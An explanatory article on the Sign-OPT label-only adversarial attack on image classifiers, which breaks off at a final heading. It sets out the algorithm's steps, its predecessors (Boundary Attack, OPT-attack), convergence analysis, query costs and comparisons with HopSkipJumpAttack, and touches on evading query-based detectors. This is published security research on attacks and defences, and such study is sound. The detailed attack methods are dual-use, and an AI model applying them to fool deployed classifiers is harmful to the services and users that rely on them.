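# The Sign-OPT attack: fooling image classifiers with fewer label-only queries

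## Label-only attacks before Sign-OPT, 2017 to 2019

Sign-OPT is an algorithm for fooling an image classifier when the attacker can see only the label it returns. It starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and searches for the smallest change that makes the label wrong. Cheng, Singh and colleagues first described it in a 2019 preprint, *Sign-OPT*, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2020. Its main idea is a test that needs only one query, meaning one input sent to the classifier and the label that comes back. The method grew out of two earlier ones, the Boundary Attack of 2017 and OPT-attack of 2018. Sign-OPT solves the same mathematical problem as OPT-attack but was designed to use fewer queries.

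### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs that any person would say show a bagel. The second has a faint added pattern, and a neural network labels it a piano. The attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any label other than "bagel", and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one, such as "piano", which is harder. Other classifiers can be fooled too. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes spam filters that researchers had fooled by 2004, nine years before the first results on deep networks.

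The usual measure of how much these attacks change an image is the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, of the change. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value, and it is called the distortion. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values. If those run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 3 means a typical change of 0.008 per value, or about two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

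The difficulty of an attack depends mostly on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which some measure of error changes with each pixel. The standard white-box attack in this literature, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W), uses gradients to minimize the distortion plus a penalty that stays high while the label is still correct. A score-based attacker doesn't have the weights but gets the classifier's probabilities, and can approximate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. A hard-label attacker, also called decision-based, gets only the top label.

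In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued that the label-only setting deserved far more attention than it had received, because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. The one known workaround was to train a surrogate model, attack it with full access, and hope that the result also fooled the target. But this requires data resembling the target's training data, and a defender can train specifically against such transfers.

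The alternative is to query the target itself, but queries cost money, and rate limits and slow responses add delays. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that Clarifai, a company selling image recognition, charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Their targeted label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image, which would cost about $6,500 at Clarifai's price.

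Label-only attacks also risk detection, because they have to send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users don't. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this pattern. It stores each user's recent queries, measures how close every new image is to its nearest stored neighbours, and flags the account for cancellation if the distance is too small. The attacker then has to open another account to continue. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, still describe label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for attacks of this kind.

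### Why gradient methods fail on labels alone

Estimating a white-box attack's gradient from labels alone fails, as the C&W penalty illustrates. The penalty compares the score of the true class with the best score among the other classes. When the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can only assign a score of 1 to that label and 0 to the others. The penalty then takes one fixed value on every correctly labelled image and another on every misclassified one, so it has no useful gradient to estimate.

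Such a function is a step. It jumps at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes, and is flat on both sides, so its gradient there is zero. An attacker who adds almost any small noise to the bagel photograph gets "bagel" back and doesn't learn which direction leads to "piano". Small noise changes the label only for images right beside the boundary, so both of the attacks below make their queries there.

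### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' attack starts with an image that is already misclassified, however different from the original, and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Most attacks instead start with the original image and alter it until the label changes.

1. Find a starting point. For an untargeted attack, draw every pixel at random and redraw until the classifier gives some label other than the true one. For a targeted attack, take any image that the classifier puts in the target class.
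2. Propose a sideways step. Draw random Gaussian noise, scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. The distance has not changed yet.
3. Add a small step towards the original, which shortens the distance by a fraction ε.
4. Query the classifier. If the label is still wrong, move to the new image. If not, stay put and draw again.

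The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curvature, and the attack shortens δ. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often the inward steps succeed. The inward steps have to become very small near the original image, and the attack has converged when ε reaches zero.

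The Boundary Attack did well for such a simple method. Against ResNet-50, a standard network for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, Brendel and colleagues got a smaller median distortion than with C&W, an attack that uses the network's gradients. The Boundary Attack also got past defensive distillation, a defence that works by hiding gradients, because it doesn't use them. But OPT-attack's developers later pointed out that the comparison with C&W had favoured the Boundary Attack, because Brendel and colleagues had run C&W with one fixed setting of its trade-off between distortion and misclassification. With the best setting for each image, C&W produced clearly smaller distortions.

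The Boundary Attack's larger problem was the number of queries it needed. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, it ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for C&W. A rejected proposal uses as many queries as an accepted one and doesn't help aim the next, because the attack draws every step from the same kind of noise. Brendel and colleagues suggested learning from past proposals, and HopSkipJumpAttack later kept the walk but added a gradient estimate. There is also no theorem that bounds how many steps the random walk needs to reach even a locally smallest distortion.

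### OPT-attack: searching over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, dealt with the step function by measuring how far one must travel from the original image in a given direction before the label changes. This replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a given image fools the classifier with a real number, which an optimizer can work with.

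Let x₀ be the original image, y₀ its true label and f(x) the label that the classifier returns for x. Let θ be a search direction, a vector with one entry for each pixel value. For an untargeted attack the boundary distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Because θ is divided by its length, ‖θ‖, only its direction matters. The attack is then a search for the direction that minimizes g(θ). If θ* is that direction, the adversarial example is x₀ + g(θ*)·θ*/‖θ*‖, and its distortion is g(θ*).

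This works because g is usually continuous even though f is not. A small change in direction generally moves the point where the ray meets the boundary only a little. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this in two dimensions with a neural network and with a decision-tree model whose boundary looks like a staircase, and g was continuous in both cases. But g jumps if one ray hits a small nearby pocket of another class and a neighbouring ray just misses it.

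The attacker has no formula for g but can measure it with queries. For a new direction, the attack tests points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, so the boundary lies between the last two points. It then runs a binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. Once the optimization has started, the attack can skip the coarse search, because a slightly altered direction should have nearly the same boundary distance as the last one. It starts from the old distance, moves out or in by 1 percent at a time until it crosses the boundary, and runs the binary search on that last step. It returns the outer end of the final interval, where the label is wrong, so the result is always an adversarial example.

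With g measurable, the attack can use zeroth-order optimization, which means minimizing a function from its values alone, without its gradient. Cheng and colleagues chose a known scheme, the randomized gradient-free method. Draw a random Gaussian vector u, move θ a tiny amount β along it (they used β = 0.005), and compute

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u.

The fraction estimates the directional derivative, the rate at which g changes as θ moves along u. Multiplying by u turns that rate into a vector, ĝ. The update θ ← θ − ηĝ, with step size η, then moves θ in the direction opposite to u if g rose along u, and in the direction of u if g fell.

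Cheng and colleagues found that a gradient estimate from one random vector was very noisy in thousands of dimensions, so they averaged 20 estimates. In the ICLR version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack* (2019), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With one vector per step, the attack stalled at an average distortion of 2.05 after about 10,000 queries. Five vectors reduced the distortion to 1.06 after 60,000 queries. Twenty reduced it only slightly further, to 1.01, and took 126,000 queries, about twice as many.

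The attack uses extra queries for two other steps. At every iteration, a backtracking line search chooses the step size by measuring g at trial points, which makes the attack more stable and removes the need to tune η by hand. In the ICLR version, the attack also begins by measuring g along 100 random directions and starts from the one with the smallest value.

### The convergence bound

Unlike the Boundary Attack, OPT-attack has a convergence theorem. The main assumption is that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradient changes between any two directions by at most a fixed constant times the distance between them. The binary search must also have an error of order βδ², and β must be at most of order δ/d, where d is the number of pixel values. Under these conditions, the attack needs at most O(d/δ²) iterations to bring the squared length of the gradient, averaged over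 the run, down to δ². (This δ is a target accuracy, unrelated to the Boundary Attack's step size.) The bound quadruples when δ is halved and doubles when the image has twice as many pixels.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, though the Boundary Attack had nothing comparable. A small gradient means that no slight turn of θ helps much, but a much better direction may exist elsewhere. The bound is also on iterations, each of which takes many queries. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for real classifiers, because networks such as ResNet-50 have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient of g can jump. For a g that is Lipschitz continuous but not smooth, Cheng and colleagues give the looser bound O(d²/δ³).

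### What the 2018 experiments found

The preprint compared the attacks on 100 random ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target. Stopping each attack at several points gave a distortion and a query count for each point. All the attacks eventually fooled the network on every image, so the useful measures are the size of the change and the number of queries it took.

| Untargeted attack on ResNet-50 | Average L2 distortion | Average queries |
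|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 5.98 | 123,407 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.77 | 260,797 |
| OPT-attack | 6.98 | 71,100 |
| OPT-attack | 4.71 | 127,086 |
| OPT-attack | 3.11 | 237,342 |
| C&W (white-box) | 1.94 | none counted |

OPT-attack's distortion was about a fifth smaller than the Boundary Attack's at around 125,000 queries, and still some 17 percent smaller at around 250,000, with fewer queries used. This was a solid but modest gain. The paper's headline figure of three to four times fewer queries comes from MNIST. On targeted attacks against CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, OPT-attack ended slightly behind, with a distortion of 0.230 after 187,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack had reached 0.221 after 141,000. The optimization clearly helped, though. The ICLR version reports that none of 480,000 random directions matched OPT-attack's ImageNet distortion of 3.11.

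Because OPT-attack needs only labels, it also works on gradient boosted decision trees. These models classify by a long series of threshold tests, so they have no useful gradient for an attack to follow, even when the attacker has the whole model. With about 30,000 queries, OPT-attack found small adversarial changes for tree models trained on MNIST and on HIGGS, a physics dataset.

Still, well over 200,000 queries for one photograph was far too many for an attacker who paid per query or was hiding from a detector. Most of the queries went to measuring g. When Cheng and colleagues returned to the method for Sign-OPT, they estimated that the binary search took tens of queries for each value of g. One gradient estimate uses twenty new values, and the line search needs more, so OPT-attack spends hundreds of queries each time it adjusts its search direction.

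## How Sign-OPT gets a search direction from single queries

Sign-OPT minimizes the same boundary distance g(θ) as OPT-attack, but without measuring it along every trial direction. Cheng and colleagues realized that an optimizer can make progress using only whether a small change in direction increases or decreases g, which a single query can determine.

### The one-query test

Suppose the attack has already measured g(θ). It draws a random vector u and turns the search direction slightly, from θ to θ + εu, where ε is a small number. Then it goes the old distance, g(θ), along the new direction and asks the classifier to label the image at that point. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer along the new direction. If the label is still correct, the boundary is normally farther away. For an untargeted attack,

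sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) = +1 if f(x₀ + g(θ)·(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖) = y₀, and −1 otherwise.

For a targeted attack, the result is −1 if the classifier returns the target label t, and +1 if it returns anything else.

In a two-dimensional example, the original image is at (0, 0) and the classifier gives the wrong label wherever the first coordinate is greater than 1. If θ is the unit vector along (1, 1), the ray meets the boundary at (1, 1), so g(θ) is about 1.414. The best direction is along the first axis, where the distance is 1.

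With ε = 0.1 and u = (0, −1), the ray turns slightly towards the first axis. The point at distance 1.414 along the new ray is about (1.07, 0.92). The classifier mislabels it, so the point lies beyond the boundary and the turn has shortened the distance to the boundary. (The new distance is 1.32, but the attack doesn't compute this number.) With u = (0, 1), the test point is about (0.93, 1.06). Its label is still correct, so this turn has lengthened the distance.

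The test can give the wrong sign. If the new ray passes through a small pocket of another class and comes out again before the test point, the label there is correct even though g has fallen. The binary search also leaves a small error in g(θ), so ε can't be so small that the turn changes g by less than that error. If ε is too large, the curvature of g can make the sign wrong. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bounds this last kind of error. If the gradient of a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, comparing two points a distance r apart can give the wrong sign only when the directional derivative is at most rL/2 in size. Vectors with such small derivatives are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so getting their signs wrong does little harm.

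### From signs to a search direction

One sign says very little about how to turn in thousands of dimensions, so Sign-OPT combines Q of them:

ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q, summed over q = 1, …, Q.

The attack adds each vector that made the distance longer to the sum and subtracts each one that made it shorter, so every term points at least slightly in the direction in which g increases. The components perpendicular to that direction are random and partly cancel. In the example, u = (0, −1) and u = (0, 1) both contribute (0, 1), so the attack lowers the second coordinate of θ. A step of 0.2 reduces the boundary distance from 1.41 to 1.23.

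The full attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting direction. For an untargeted attack, take the best of 100 random directions, as OPT-attack does. For a targeted attack, use the directions towards 100 training images of the target class instead.
2. Draw Q = 200 random vectors and run the one-query test on each.
3. Average the signed vectors to get ĝ.
4. Choose the step size η with OPT-attack's line search, and update θ to θ − ηĝ.
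5. Measure g at the new θ by binary search, because the next round of tests needs an accurate distance. Return to step 2.

Each Sign-OPT iteration uses 200 queries to test 200 random vectors, plus a smaller number for the line search and the final measurement. OPT-attack uses a similar number of queries to get more detailed information about only 20 random vectors.

Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 after tuning on a small set of images. They found that Q didn't affect the attack's final distortion. Small values gave noisy estimates and slowed convergence, while large values required many queries for each estimate.

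### How much accuracy the sign costs

A natural worry is that the attack throws away too much by keeping only the sign. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, derived a formula that helps to answer this. They measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their analysis covers a variant of Sign-OPT in which the q random vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular to each other. In d dimensions the expected cosine is

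√q · Γ(d/2) / (Γ((d+1)/2) · √π) ≈ √(2q/(πd)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component along the gradient with an average size of about √(2/(πd)). The signs make all q of these components positive, so they add up to about q times that size. The sum of q perpendicular unit vectors has length √q, and dividing by this length gives the approximation above.

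If the attack had the exact directional derivative along each of the same vectors, its best estimate would have a cosine of about √(q/d). Keeping only the signs multiplies this by √(2/π), or 0.80, which lowers the cosine by about a fifth.

But exact derivatives take more queries. The table assumes ten for each derivative, which favors OPT-attack, since Cheng and colleagues say each one takes tens of queries.

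| Dataset | Pixel values (d) | 200 signs (200 queries) | 200 exact derivatives (2,000 queries) | 20 exact derivatives (200 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

For the same 200 queries, the signs give a cosine about two and a half times as high as exact derivatives do. Exact derivatives would do better only if each took fewer than π/2 (about 1.6) queries. The original Sign-OPT draws independent Gaussian vectors, which are not exactly perpendicular, but this makes little difference in high dimensions. Even on MNIST, it lowers the cosine only from 0.40 to about 0.37.

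Ma and colleagues nevertheless write that the sign trick significantly reduces the accuracy of the gradient estimate, and they use this to motivate their own attack, which adds guesses from surrogate models. Their formula gives little support for blaming the sign. The estimate on ImageNet is poor, at more than 88 degrees from the true gradient, but an estimate from exact derivatives along the same 200 vectors would be almost as far off. The main problem is that 200 random vectors cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Information from a surrogate model can help with that, whether or not the attack uses signs.

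Sign-OPT can work with such poor estimates because a step only has to go slightly downhill. For a smooth function, a well-chosen step guarantees a decrease proportional to the square of the cosine. On ImageNet, this decrease is less than a thousandth of what the exact gradient would give, so the attack needs many iterations. The squared cosine is also roughly proportional to Q, so doubling Q roughly doubles both the progress per step and the number of test queries. This may be why the exact choice of Q matters so little. A very small Q is still wasteful, because every iteration also needs queries for a line search and a measurement of g.

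### The link to one-bit measurement

*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020), which comes from outside the adversarial-attack literature, explains the same estimator in a different way. It studies how to minimize a function when one can only ask which of two points has the larger value. The main motivation is human feedback. For example, a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton can say which of two settings is more comfortable but can't reliably rate comfort numerically. The paper also mentions label-only attacks as an application, and names Sign-OPT as the only earlier algorithm known to its authors that estimates a gradient from comparisons.

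Cai and colleagues treat the gradient as an unknown signal and each comparison as a one-bit measurement, which gives the sign of the gradient's inner product with a known random vector. Enough of these bits determine the gradient's direction, even if some are wrong, provided that each is right more than half the time. They can't determine its length, because doubling the gradient doesn't change any of the signs. ĝ therefore doesn't show how steep g is and gives little guidance on how far to move, which is one reason a line search is useful in Sign-OPT.

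Their estimator finds the vector z of length at most 1 that agrees best with the measured signs, meaning that it maximizes Σ y_q (u_q · z), where y_q is the sign measured for u_q. Without other constraints, the solution is the sum of the signed vectors scaled to length 1, which is Sign-OPT's estimate. Cai and colleagues add a constraint that favours gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. If about s coordinates matter, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as s·log(2d/s), which is far less than d when s is small. Sign-OPT doesn't assume a concentrated gradient, so it can't use this to reduce the number of comparisons when the gradient of g is concentrated.

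Without some structure of this kind, estimating a gradient accurately takes a very large number of queries. Tao and colleagues proved that estimating the direction of a gradient in n dimensions to within an error δ takes on the order of n·log(1/δ) comparisons, and gave an algorithm that achieves this. It first computes the same signed sum over a full set of n perpendicular vectors. They show that the sum's expected cosine with the gradient is at least 0.7, consistent with the 0.80 that Ma and colleagues' formula gives for q = d. The algorithm then refines each coordinate by binary search. In tests with 100 dimensions, it used about nine comparisons per dimension to reach an average error of 0.007. At that rate, a single gradient for an ImageNet photograph would take about 1.4 million queries, enough for Sign-OPT to take thousands of rough steps.

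### SVM-OPT and ZO-SignSGD

Cheng and colleagues also tried to get more out of the same 200 signs. Each sign shows on which side of a plane the gradient lies, so one can look for a vector z that is on the correct side of all 200 planes. This is the problem that a support vector machine (SVM) solves when it separates two classes of points, with the random vectors as the points and the signs as their classes. The resulting attack, SVM-OPT, finds the shortest z for which y_q (u_q · z) ≥ 1 for every q, and uses z in place of ĝ. (The paper prints the condition as u_q · z ≥ y_q, which wouldn't force z onto the correct side when the sign is negative.)

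SVM-OPT performed almost identically to Sign-OPT in all of Cheng and colleagues' settings, because 200 random vectors in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and had length 1, the shortest z that meets all the conditions would be the sum of the signed vectors, so both methods would give the same direction. Ma and colleagues later found SVM-OPT slightly worse on one vision transformer, with a mean distortion of 5.07 after 10,000 queries compared with 4.57 for Sign-OPT. SVM-OPT also has to solve an optimization problem at every iteration, so there is little reason to prefer it.

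A comparison with ZO-SignSGD tested the one-query idea separately from the rest of the algorithm. Sijia Liu, a co-author of Sign-OPT, and others published ZO-SignSGD in 2019 for attackers who can see the classifier's scores. ZO-SignSGD replaces every entry of the estimated gradient with its sign, +1 or −1, while Sign-OPT takes only the sign of the change in g and leaves the entries of u as they are.

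Cheng and colleagues adapted ZO-SignSGD to the label-only setting in two ways. One version measured g by binary search, which was inefficient. The other used the one-query test and needed fewer queries, so the test also helps an optimizer other than Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT did better than both versions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Sign-OPT keeping the sizes of the entries in its gradient estimate, while ZO-SignSGD keeps only their signs. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Reducing a Gaussian vector's entries to +1 and −1 gives a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.8. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the cosine between ZO-SignSGD's estimate and the true gradient should be about a fifth lower than it would be if the sizes were kept.

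### What the convergence results guarantee

Cheng and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for Sign-OPT under three assumptions. The gradient of g must change at a limited rate, as in the theorem for OPT-attack. Its length must never exceed some constant σ. And the noise in the gradient estimate must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. With suitably small values of ε and η, the expected length of the gradient after T iterations is then

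E‖∇g(θ)‖ = O(√d/√T + d/√Q).

The proof treats the Q signed vectors as votes on whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Under the noise assumption, each vote is right more than half the time, so the majority becomes more reliable as Q grows. The second term of the bound, d/√Q, comes from the entries where the majority is still wrong.

This term doesn't shrink however long the attack runs. Ignoring constants, at Q = 200 it is about 55σ for MNIST, 217σ for CIFAR-10 and 10,600σ for ImageNet. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gradient is never longer than σ, so the bound is not useful at the setting that Cheng and colleagues used. To bring the second term down to σ, Q would have to be at least on the order of d², which is more than nine million queries per iteration for CIFAR-10.

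The printed proof also ends with d/T as the first term instead of √d/√T. This is probably a misprint, because the step size in the theorem leads to √d/√T.

The second term seems to come from the proof rather than the attack. If the signs are correct, the average of sign(∇g · u)·u over all Gaussian vectors u points exactly along the gradient. The errors in individual estimates are then random and average out over many small steps. Under the same smoothness assumption, the standard argument for gradient descent gives a bound of order √((1 + d/Q)/T), which goes to zero as T grows, even with Q = 200.

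Cai and colleagues state that Sign-OPT needs O(d³/δ²) queries to come within δ of the minimum when the function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. This agrees with the theorem if T is of order d/δ and Q is of order d²/δ. The bound is far too high to predict how many queries the attack uses in practice. For an ImageNet photograph, d³ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁵, while real runs take tens of thousands of queries.

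In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove that Sign-OPT converges at a better rate, O((ln T)/T), when the objective is smooth and convex. They compare this with O(1/T²) for an idealized version of their own attack, which adds momentum. Neither rate has the term that stays fixed as T grows.

But g is not convex, even for the flat boundary in the example above. The boundary distance is 1 along the direction (1, 0) and 2.24 along (2, 4). At the midpoint, (1.5, 2), a convex function would be at most the average of these distances, 1.62, but g is 1.67. g is also non-convex near any θ where its gradient isn't zero, because it depends on the direction of θ but not its length. Xu and colleagues' rates may still be a fair guide to which method is faster, but they don't guarantee that Sign-OPT finds the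 smallest distortion.

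## The 2020 experiments and the comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack

The case for Sign-OPT therefore depends on experiments. Cheng and colleagues attacked 100 random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used nine-layer convolutional networks from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work, with accuracies of 99.5 and 82.5 percent respectively. For ImageNet, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76 percent.

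Cheng and colleagues compared distortions after fixed numbers of queries. They also reported a success rate, the share of images with a distortion below 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3.0 on ImageNet.

Besides the Boundary Attack and OPT-attack, Cheng and colleagues included Guessing Smart, a 2018 refinement of the Boundary Attack by Thomas Brunner and others. It draws its random steps from directions that are more likely to work. One of its three sources of guidance is a surrogate model, which Cheng and colleagues disabled to keep the comparison fair, so Guessing Smart was tested in a weaker form.

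### Results against the older attacks

Each cell gives the L2 distortion, with the success rate in brackets.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST, 14,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 8,000 queries | ImageNet, 4,000 queries | ImageNet, 30,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.13 (16.3%) | 2.84 (7.6%) | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT-attack | 1.76 (36%) | 0.43 (53%) | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
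| Guessing Smart | 1.68 (43%) | 0.25 (80%) | 16.69 (12%) | 13.27 (12%) | 12.88 (12%) |
| Sign-OPT | 1.09 (94%) | 0.16 (90%) | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's distortion was less than a fifth of the distortion from OPT-attack and the Boundary Attack at 30,000 queries, and a little over a quarter of theirs at 160,000.

Guessing Smart was ahead at 4,000 queries on ImageNet, with 16.69 against Sign-OPT's 23.19. It then barely improved, and its success rate was 12 percent at all three budgets. Its restricted choice of directions may explain both the quick start and the stall, though unsuitable settings could also have caused the stall.

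Cheng and colleagues label these distortions as averages, but they are almost certainly medians. The paper gives the median as its main measure, and its text describes the ImageNet figure of 2.99 as a median. In all 39 pairs of distortion and success rate that the paper lists, the distortion is below the success threshold exactly when the success rate is at least 50 percent, as expected of a median. The Boundary Attack's success rate of 41.6 percent can't come from exactly 100 images, so its figures may come from a different sample.

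C&W, a white-box attack included for reference, reached distortions of 0.88 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on ImageNet. Sign-OPT's final distortion was larger on MNIST but smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.13 after 12,000 queries) and ImageNet (1.21). An attacker with the gradients has strictly more information, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results mainly show that C&W, as run here, didn't find the nearest adversarial examples.

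For the targeted tests, Cheng and colleagues gave every attack the same random target label for each image and the same starting direction. On MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match C&W's average distortion of 1.51, and the other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000. The targeted comparison covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the paper shows a few example images from Sign-OPT.

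### How HopSkipJumpAttack works

The main results leave out HopSkipJumpAttack (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which appeared as a preprint about six months before Sign-OPT. HopSkipJumpAttack keeps the Boundary Attack's walk towards the original image but uses every label to estimate a direction.

For an untargeted attack, HopSkipJumpAttack blends the original image with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes. It then repeats these steps.

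1. Run a binary search on the straight line from the current misclassified image to the original. This gives a point x_t next to the boundary, on the wrong-label side. With the paper's stopping rule, the search takes 26 queries for an ImageNet photograph.
2. Draw B random vectors of length 1 and query the point x_t + δu for each vector u, where δ is very small. Average the vectors, with a plus sign if the label was wrong and a minus sign if it was correct. The average estimates the direction that leads straight into the wrong-label region, at right angles to the boundary.
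3. Move from x_t in that direction. The first step to try is the current distortion divided by √t, where t is the number of the iteration. Halve it until the new image has a wrong label.
4. Return to the boundary by running step 1 from the new image.

B is 100 in the first iteration and grows in proportion to √t, so the fourth iteration uses 200 vectors, as many as Sign-OPT. A budget of 25,000 queries is enough for about 50 iterations.

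Step 3 usually moves the image away from the original, and the distance shrinks when the attack then moves back toward the original. In the earlier example, the boundary is flat and lies where the first coordinate is 1. Suppose the attack is at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the original, and has estimated the direction perfectly as (1, 0). The first step takes it to (2.41, 1), which is 2.61 away. The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 0.41), which is only 1.08 away.

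Chen and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. At such a point, moving slightly along the boundary doesn't shorten the distance to that image much. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the exact direction in step 2, so it doesn't cover the label-only attack. It also requires steps that shrink faster than 1/√t relative to the distortion, but the algorithm starts its step-size search at exactly 1/√t. Cheng and colleagues write that HopSkipJumpAttack has no convergence-rate analysis, which is fair for the attack as run, although the theorem gives a rate for the idealized version.

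### How the two estimates differ

Both attacks average random vectors with signs that cost one query each. They differ in where they put the test points:

- HopSkipJumpAttack: x_t + δu
- Sign-OPT: x₀ + g(θ)·(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖

HopSkipJumpAttack's points surround a boundary point, some nearer the original image and some farther away, whereas Sign-OPT's points all lie at distance g(θ) from the original.

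The two estimates are nevertheless closely related. HopSkipJumpAttack returns to the boundary along a line to the original image, so only the part of its previous step at right angles to the old line changes the search direction. For a smooth boundary, this part points the same way as Sign-OPT's step down the gradient of g. With perfect estimates, both attacks would therefore turn the search direction the same way, though not necessarily by the same amount.

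Cheng and colleagues argue that HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate is noisier than Sign-OPT's. They call the first a one-point estimate and the second a two-point estimate, terms from zeroth-order optimization. A one-point method multiplies u by the function's value at a single nearby point, while a two-point method uses the difference between two values. One-point methods are usually much noisier because the value can be large even where the function is flat.

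This argument doesn't carry over well to signs. HopSkipJumpAttack takes its signs around a point on the boundary, where the sign already changes, so there is no large value to subtract. Sign-OPT also makes only one new query per vector and compares it with a distance it measured once. Both methods sum random vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1.

A formula from Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, allows a direct check. They extended HopSkipJumpAttack to classifiers with random outputs and derived the expected cosine between its estimate and the true direction. For an ordinary classifier and a point exactly on the boundary, n vectors in d dimensions give about

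1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n)) ≈ √(2n/(πd)) when n is much smaller than d.

This matches the approximation that Ma and colleagues found for Sign-OPT.

HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate does get noisier when the binary search stops short of the boundary. Most test points then have the same label, and the sum contains a surplus of random vectors with the same sign. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean sign, φ̄, from each one:

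(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄)·u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if the test with u_b gave a wrong label and −1 otherwise. If every test gives the same label, the corrected estimate is zero instead of a random direction. With a 75 to 25 split, the correction removes roughly a quarter of the variance. It does little when the split is nearly even. Sign-OPT can suffer from the same imbalance if its measurement of g(θ) is slightly off, and it has no such correction.

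Cheng and colleagues used the variance claim to explain why HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first but Sign-OPT caught up and ended slightly ahead. The geometry of the test points explains this better. Near the smallest distortion, the boundary is almost at right angles to the line from the original image. Most of the direction that HopSkipJumpAttack estimates then lies along this line and is undone when the attack returns to the boundary. The useful sideways part shrinks, but its random error does not. Sign-OPT's signs depend almost entirely on the sideways part from the start.

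The size of this effect can be calculated for a flat boundary. With the same number of vectors, HopSkipJumpAttack's sideways accuracy is 87 percent of Sign-OPT's when the distortion is twice the minimum, but only 42 percent when it is 10 percent above the minimum. Sign-OPT's real advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because real boundaries curve and errors in g(θ) matter more as the gradient of g gets smaller. HopSkipJumpAttack also makes up some of the difference by using more vectors in later iterations. Its early lead may come simply from using fewer queries at the start, since Sign-OPT compares 100 random directions before its first step and then uses 200 vectors for every estimate.

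### Does Sign-OPT need 5 to 10 times fewer queries?

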